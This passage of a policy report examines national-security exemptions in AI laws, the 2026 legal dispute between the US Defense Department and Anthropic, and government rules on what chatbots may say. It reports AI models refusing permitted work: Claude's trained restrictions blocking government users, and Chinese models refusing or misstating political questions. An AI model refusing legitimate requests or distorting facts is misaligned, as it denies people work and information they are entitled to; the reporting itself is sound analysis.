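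Under the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, because the Council's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside its remit. The drafters had more choice about national security. Verfassungsblog notes that the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, doesn't exclude it.

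South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. The Act leaves the executive to specify, by presidential decree, which systems are exempt. It does classify AI that analyses biometric data for criminal investigations as "high-impact", a category that carries extra duties.

The United States has no comparable general law. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. It doesn't cover AI in "national security systems". By statute, these include systems for intelligence work, commanding troops and weapons, whether an agency or its contractor runs them, but not systems for routine business such as payroll. Agencies identify their own national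 security systems.

President Trump's July 2025 order on ideologically neutral language models also told officials to allow exceptions for national security systems. An intelligence agency could therefore buy a model that the government would consider too biased for the tax agency to use.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and restricted both to the "non-military domain". Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in other UN forums. The restriction does not cover policing or domestic surveillance, so the panel can report on those.

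| Instrument | What is exempt | Who decides | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, security services and armed forces | AI for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes | The government concerned, unless a regulator or court objects | National law, human rights treaties, and EU data protection law in many cases that involve private companies |
| EU AI Act, police and border agencies | Some uses that would otherwise fall under a ban; public registration | A court or independent authority for each use of live facial recognition | Most duties on high-risk systems, from December 2027 for new systems |
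| Council of Europe AI convention | National defence; activities that protect national security | Each country | International law, including human rights treaties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for defence or national security | The executive, by presidential decree | Other Korean law |
| US budget office memorandum (2025) | AI in national security systems | The agency concerned, under a statutory definition | The Constitution, surveillance law, and the security agencies' own rules |
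| UN panel and dialogue | All military AI | The General Assembly | The laws of war; talks in other UN forums |

### Who asked for the European exemptions

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only military systems. National governments added an exclusion for national security during the negotiations. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) reconstructed part of those negotiations in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the cross-border reporting team Investigate Europe. The three journalists drew on more than 100 documents, including minutes of closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors.

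In November 2022 France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. The European Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 to ban all live facial recognition in public places, including by the police.

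By autumn 2023, EU governments were arguing about specific police powers. Spain, which was chairing their meetings, called predictive policing an important tool. According to Maggiore and colleagues, Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted to using it. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also opposed a complete ban. Greece, where many migrants enter the EU, demanded that any ban on live biometric identification exempt prisons and border zones. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted to let the police use the technology for more crimes than the 16 on the final list.

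Some of these requests closely match the governments' own stakes. Spain defended a tool its police already had, and Greece asked for freedom to use AI at its borders. France had just legalised AI video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics, a measure its constitutional court approved in May 2023.

France also had a commercial stake, because it is home to the AI company Mistral. In November 2023, its delegation warned that tighter limits might drive companies to parts of the world where fundamental rights were disregarded. This argument was about industry, so France was weighing more than public safety in a debate about surveillance.

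The documents are better evidence of what the governments wanted than of why they wanted it, so a match between a government's stakes and its requests is weaker evidence of self-interest than it may seem. A country with many border crossings would ask for border powers whether it was protecting its agencies or had learned from experience what they needed. France wrote in a submission that the police should be able to search for someone by a religious or political badge when that person was involved in violent extremism, and many voters would probably agree. The journalists also chose which remarks to quote, and several of their sources were anonymous.

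The last round of talks, in December 2023, lasted a day and a half. One official recalled that the negotiators worked through the night and turned to the bans at six in the morning. A source in the Parliament called the battle over national security "one of the toughest and we lost it". The negotiators did keep a safeguard from the Commission's first draft that requires a court or independent authority to approve each use of live facial recognition.

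Governments were lenient towards companies as well as themselves. The final text lets companies judge whether some of their own products count as high-risk, although the Parliament's legal service worried that this left too much to their discretion.

Critics mostly objected that "national security" had no clear limits. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed court decisions on the subject and concluded in *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* that states can easily stretch the definition to avoid scrutiny. The European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology also criticised the exemption. Campaigners feared that governments would extend it to migration, where an agency can describe almost any traveller as a possible threat.

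Hungary shows how an ordinary police matter could test the limits of the AI Act's national-security exemption. In 2025 it let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned gatherings, including Pride marches. Three civil-liberties groups asked the European Commission to start proceedings against Hungary for breaking the Act. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reported that the Hungarian government had not claimed the exemption but could easily have tried. Governments also had little reason to fear the Act's ordinary enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action over a banned practice a year after the bans took effect.

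### The clash with the Court of Justice

The governments insisted on exempting private contractors after losing an argument about them in court. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two sets of cases on national security and telephone and internet records.

The campaign group Privacy International had challenged a British system in which telecoms companies gave the intelligence agencies bulk records of their customers' communications. The other cases concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such records. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, was one of the challengers. The governments argued that EU law didn't apply, because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

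The Court disagreed. EU law does not apply to security work that a government does itself, but when the government orders a private company to store or hand over data, EU privacy law applies because it regulates what the company does. The Court then ruled that this law forbade indiscriminate bulk transfers to intelligence agencies.

It still allowed some kinds of bulk storage. A government that faced a serious threat, present or foreseeable, could order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time, provided that a court or independent body could review the order. This gave governments a power they wanted but imposed conditions on its use, roughly as the AI Act now does for live facial recognition.

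In 2021 the governments tried to reverse the ruling's effect by adding a security exemption for both public and private bodies to a planned privacy regulation. That regulation never became law, but Verfassungsblog notes that nearly the same wording appears in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou argues that this exemption conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act.

Governments can plausibly reply that the Court was interpreting older privacy laws, and that lawmakers who write a new law can choose what it covers. Nothing obviously obliges them to set accuracy standards for an intelligence agency's software. This argument is weaker for personal data, because the Court also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which a regulation cannot override. In Vogiatzoglou's view, EU data protection law therefore still applies when a security agency's AI uses information that a private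 company collected. The European Commission also accepts the general principle, and its guidelines quote the Court's warning that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

### Testing the governments' reasons

Governments usually justify the exemptions by citing the limits of their legal powers, the need for secrecy, or separate military rules. If any of these is the real reason, the law should contain evidence of it.

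Limits on legal powers only partly explain these exemptions. The EU has authority over much of policing but not over national security, which fits the AI Act's conditions for police and exemption for security services fairly well. But the Act also exempts private contractors, even though the Court had said EU law could apply to them. Nor do legal limits explain why South Korea's parliament left out its intelligence service or why the White House left security agencies out of its safeguards, since both had the power to include them.

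Secrecy is a good reason to withhold records from the public and to choose inspectors who can keep secrets, but not to exempt a system from rules, because officials can test it in secret. The EU already follows this principle by listing police AI systems in a non-public register.

The United States tried something similar in October 2024, when President Biden issued a framework for how its military and intelligence agencies use AI. It forbade some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of others. This shows that security agencies can work under written AI rules, though the next president can revoke them.

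Secrecy is a very weak reason for the UN's scientific panel on AI to leave out military uses. The panel assesses existing research and can't demand anyone's files, so it could discuss military AI without exposing any operations. Military uses were more likely left out because governments already discuss weapons elsewhere and because the exclusion made it easier to agree on the panel.

Militaries do have their own AI rules. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive bans no type of weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles that no outside body enforces. They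 include lawfulness, reliability and "governability", which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The armed forces write these rules, interpret them and can suspend them, so the rules are a much weaker check than a court. They still have some value, because an army has its own reasons to want weapons that work. A weapon that fires at the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill the army's own soldiers. Like the pilot's stake, this one serves other people as well as its holder. But it doesn't extend to everyone, because an army loses much less when its weapons reliably hit people who should never have been targets.

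When AI laws exempt domestic surveillance, fewer other rules take their place than for military AI. Military directives mostly don't address domestic surveillance, and the laws of war apply only in armed conflict. In the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's lawmakers explained the military exemption by calling international law the better framework. For national security, they cited its "operational needs" and the member states' sole responsibility for it, and the only other rules they mentioned were the "specific national rules" that apply to it.

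Experts disagree about how much these national rules protect people. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little effect, because constitutions and other national laws still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied that such protection usually comes after the harm, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Both may be right, in different countries, since intelligence oversight bodies vary greatly in their powers. Someone whom a secret system has put on a watchlist may never know they have reason to complain.

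Exemptions that also cover contractors are harder to interpret. If an exemption is based on what a weapon does, it should apply whether a company or a ministry builds the weapon. But this also lets a company with a commercial stake escape the rules by working for a customer with a security stake. That combination should worry both critics who want to disqualify companies from setting AI values and those who want to disqualify governments.

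The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain an exemption that is much easier to defend, because it is tied to a task and open to private testers as well as the police. The amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but make an exception for investigators who need such material to catch offenders, where national law permits it. The exception can also cover testers who check that a system refuses to produce the material.

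The exemptions follow the interests of security agencies more closely than those of governments as a whole. Governments do make rules for themselves: the US memorandum governs the government's own civilian agencies, not private companies, and the EU wrote a ban specifically for its police. The official reasons explain much of the exemption for weapons, but self-interest explains more of the exemption for domestic surveillance in the name of national security, because the EU version covers private suppliers despite the Court's rulings and lets a government rely on it without telling anyone. A confidential record of these uses, open to a regulator with security clearance, would have kept the agencies' secrets and allowed the regulator to check the national security claim.

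## The dispute between the US government and Anthropic

AI laws mostly exempt military and intelligence uses, so the limits on those uses often come from a contract between an agency and its supplier. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic failed to agree on such a contract. The government went further than an ordinary customer, who would have bought from another supplier. The department labelled Anthropic a risk to national security, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

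### The "any lawful use" clause

The fullest public account of the dispute is the August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch the strike itself.

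In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this general policy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause can't forbid anything the law allows, so the only limits on use are the law and the government's reading of it. For autonomous weapons, those limits are the laws of war and a directive that the department wrote and can waive.

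Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on weapons and surveillance. Amodei defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, which its developer is well placed to judge. He defended the surveillance limit partly on technical grounds too, warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. But his main argument was that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a company has no special authority on that question.

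OpenAI accepted the department's wording. It announced its own agreement just as Anthropic's talks collapsed, saying that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes and that the contract referred to existing surveillance law and the department's policy on autonomous weapons. These terms covered the same two subjects as Anthropic's but relied on the government's rules instead of a separate ban. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business OpenAI was winning, told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

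### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

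Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

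On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different laws. Both relied heavily on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced his decision. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that he did not object to that use.

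Michael had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei, so he was judging whether Anthropic's refusal of a term he wanted made the company a danger to the country. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, but the California court found that Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation it reviewed. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

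### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had reserved challenges under one of the two laws for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who suspended the government's measures on 26 March. MacKenzie's *Court Blocks Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she called it "an Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. Her order left the department free to stop using Claude and buy from another company.

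Lin's final judgment, on 27 August, struck down the measures. The law in her case, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive computer system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and an openly stated contract term is not covert. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any, although the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers and Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers.

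Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The same two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk. The first threat of a designation came after newspapers had reported the disagreement. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown.

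Lin was not persuaded by the claim about sabotage. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests every new version before using it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having argued publicly with the department. She also pointed out that officials had begun working with the company on its new Mythos model in April, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly started using it.

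American courts give the government more freedom to penalise speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin refused to apply the more lenient standard, because a ban covering every agency and every defence contractor's private business was "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power". The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. When she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyers would not answer yes or no.

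### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals judges were less willing to intervene, and in April they declined to suspend the other designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to their order as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

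On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a 2018 federal purchasing law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to, among other things, deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, the law can apply to a supplier that has no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference.

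The majority also viewed the technology differently from Lin. Anthropic might be unable to reach an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use the same version forever. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had treated this as a fault that Anthropic promptly helped to fix, but Katsas counted it as evidence that the department couldn't be sure Claude would follow instructions. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

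On free speech, the majority agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the department had acted because the company refused the clause. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority noted that the department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January, and it acted only when he turned down the clause.

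Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", read alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", means deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Since she thought the law gave Hegseth no power to act, she did not need to decide the speech question.

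Henderson's warning matters to anyone who sets AI values, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, including those that have accepted "any lawful use". If training a refusal into a model can count as manipulating it, a defense secretary could in principle threaten to exclude any of them. The secretary would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make what it called a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude, which suggests that this requirement may not restrain a secretary much.

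### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the difference comes from the laws and from what each court was reviewing.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures under review | A designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Excluding Claude from the department's supply chain |
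| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Measures struck down | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They did not rule on the government-wide ban or the order about contractors' private business.

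The two courts disagreed about motive, and the timing can't settle it. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the clause and publicly criticised the department, so measures imposed a day later are consistent with either motive. The content of the measures is more informative. Excluding Claude from military systems makes sense as a response to the refusal. Stopping the housing finance regulator from using it, or forbidding a contractor to use it in unrelated work, does nothing to protect a military operation and looks much more like punishment. The memorandum's complaints about the press also suggest that Lin's explanation is at least partly right.

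The party of the president who appointed each judge doesn't fully explain the split. Trump appointed both members of the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

Neither ruling is final. The government appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

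### The export order of June 2026

While the appeals judges were considering the case, another department used a different power against Anthropic. On 12 June the company announced it was disabling access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government had ordered it to cut off everyone who was not an American national. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to new models.

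The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. The company called the weaknesses minor and said other developers' models had them too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one as broadly as this order, which applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

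The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then some observers suspected that it was meant to pressure Anthropic, because nobody had explained why it covered only one company's models, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider his designation nine days before the order. This evidence is thin, since a government can reasonably worry about powerful models with weak safeguards, and other parts of the same government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. Just Security adds that, without a broader safety law, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private orders to single companies.

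The government's secrecy is easier to criticise than its motive, because outsiders, including the foreign customers who lost access, could not tell a real emergency from a bargaining move. In February the government had complained that Anthropic's limits on the military were too strict, and in June it was apparently concerned that the limits on everyone else were too weak. The two complaints are consistent if a capable model is useful in American hands and dangerous in other people's. That may be right, but it is a judgment about American security, not about what is good for people in general.

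### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

The government has a good case on the central point of the contract dispute. A buyer may turn down terms it dislikes, as both Lin and the D.C. Circuit accepted. An army also has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might object during a campaign. Michael said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a general would have reason to be alarmed.

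Still, Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" implies. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department was using Claude. It could have sued over a breach or declined to supply the next version, but it could not have stopped a mission. The department had more reason to worry about the refusals trained into the model, and it could test for those.

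The critics' case depends on what the government did beyond refusing to buy from Anthropic. A company in a dispute with a supplier can cancel an order and complain, but it can't declare the supplier a national security risk, threaten to take its product by law, or tell thousands of other firms to avoid it. After the February announcements, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin noted that the point of a public example is to influence others, who in this case were the companies that train the rest of the world's AI models.

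This is close to what the parity argument predicts. The department had a stake in using AI without limits, it had the power to punish a company that insisted on some, and the same few officials decided how to use that power. The D.C. Circuit majority considered this arrangement proper. The judges wrote that in "our Republic" it is the president and the secretary of war who must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That is hard to dispute as a statement about who runs the armed forces, but it is a less convincing reason to let an official decide whether a company he is negotiating with is a threat.

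Yet the government did not get everything it wanted. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, and the officials she overruled had to defend themselves in public with evidence. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Only one brief supported the government. The number of briefs doesn't show who was right, and some of Anthropic's supporters had stakes too. CCIA, which joined one of the briefs and whose criticism of the ruling is among the most detailed, is a trade association for technology companies.

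Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the dispute. It was preparing to sell shares to investors, and a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff. The government's lawyers cited reports that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, although Lin gave these little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. But standing on principle also meant turning down a major customer and risking far more than the contract was worth. Both principle and commercial interest may have motivated Anthropic, and outsiders cannot measure how much each mattered.

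One case isn't enough to tell how governments usually treat AI companies. Reuters called the designation unprecedented, and a different administration might simply have changed suppliers. Few other governments could threaten a leading developer with the loss of so much business. The case does establish that the United States has the legal tools to press a developer over its model's limits, and that at least one appeals court will let it use some of them.

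Both courts could rule only on how the government had treated a supplier, not on whether AI should choose military targets or sift through Americans' personal data. Like Rozenshtein, defence and AI specialists urged Congress to settle those questions by law, in an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation.

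## What governments require AI models to say

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a government may do with a model it buys. Some governments also make rules about what models tell people, which sets AI values directly. Officials have a stake in these rules because people ask chatbots about politics, and the answers can make officials look good or bad.

One test of a government's content rule is whether it protects people from harm or the standing of those in office. A rule against sexual conversations with children isn't suspect, because it protects children, but a rule against naming a jailed dissident protects the officials who jailed him.

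### China's rules and the tests for new models

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, quotes the article that requires output to uphold "core socialist values". The article bans content that incites people to subvert the state, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. But it also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, and requires developers to prevent discrimination.

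In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, turned these duties into tests. It listed 31 risks, from incitement against the state to breaches of privacy and of trade secrets. Eight of them come under the heading of core socialist values, which puts damage to the country's image in the same group as terrorism and pornography. The developer writes its own banks of questions and has to meet three pass marks:

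| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether ordinary answers avoid the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so the model must be able to discuss politics without producing anything on the forbidden list. A national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025.

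The developer can run the tests itself or hire an assessor. If the service could influence public opinion or help people organise, the developer must then file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

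The regulator keeps checking models after launch. Pan and Xu cite research by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on audits in which officials examined how often models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. In 2025 the regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and afterwards reported that companies such as 360 had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content", so some of the same filters protect both children and the Communist Party.

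Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, describe China's policy as a response to a "stability risk", American policy as a response to an "innovation gap", and European policy as a response to a "trust deficit". Stability can be good for the public, and Chinese officials could argue that separatist violence hurts ordinary people first. The audits of Chinese models help show how much of the censorship this argument could justify.

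### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, did no worse than the American models.

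Some of the errors are hard to explain as protection of the public. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Liu in fact won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for calling for political reform. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

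Chinese models might differ for reasons unrelated to the law, such as their training data or weaker engineering. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. Asking questions in English instead of Chinese also made less difference than using an American model instead of a Chinese one. Both results suggest deliberate restriction. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the sample from before the 2023 measures took effect, although its academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

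The study can't prove that the law caused the refusals, because nobody can observe the same models without the law. It is also somewhat dated, since Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and DeepSeek was the only Chinese model they tested in 2025. They used the models through a programming interface, so they may have missed censorship in the consumer apps, some of which delete whole conversations.

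### The American order on "woke AI"

The American rules apply to the AI models the government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. This seems to allow a model with a disclosed slant, although the same principle calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

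The budget office explained how to apply the order that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to ask every vendor for at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested it
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

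An agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that pair questions about opposing political positions. It may ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Read literally, that includes state governments such as California's as well as foreign ones such as China's. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

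Unlike the Chinese standard, the memo contains no required questions or pass marks. This gives vendors more freedom, but it also leaves the buyer to decide what counts as neutral. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, released a draft contract clause. Under that clause, the government itself could judge a system's compliance and suspend its use until satisfied, according to *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

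After companies objected, the agency improved the procedure. Its June version promised vendors written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem before they had to pay removal costs, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had complaints, including about the neutrality principles, Will (2026) found in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final language would take effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance on the two principles the same month, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

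A fair procedure doesn't settle what neutrality means. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Psychologists and economists study both. If a model explains their evidence, a contracting officer could treat the answer as truth-seeking or as dogma, and that officer works for an administration with a strong view on the matter. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying, when he signed the order, that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The budget office's memo and the June contract clause dropped DEI from the neutrality principle, which makes the wording more even-handed but doesn't change who interprets it.

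The order is much milder than China's law. An American company that ignores it loses its federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot without meeting the content rules. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A law that imposed its neutrality principle on all models would also face a serious challenge under the First Amendment.

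In practice the difference may be smaller. A developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may give everybody the government's version. Companies that watched the Anthropic dispute may also suspect that they would lose more than the contract by refusing.

### Influence through training data

Governments can shape models without regulating AI, because developers train models on internet text and governments write a lot of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six linked studies, mostly about China.

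They began with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. In a large public set of training data, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents shared long passages with these articles. That was 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24 percent among those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of the material by blocking those sites.

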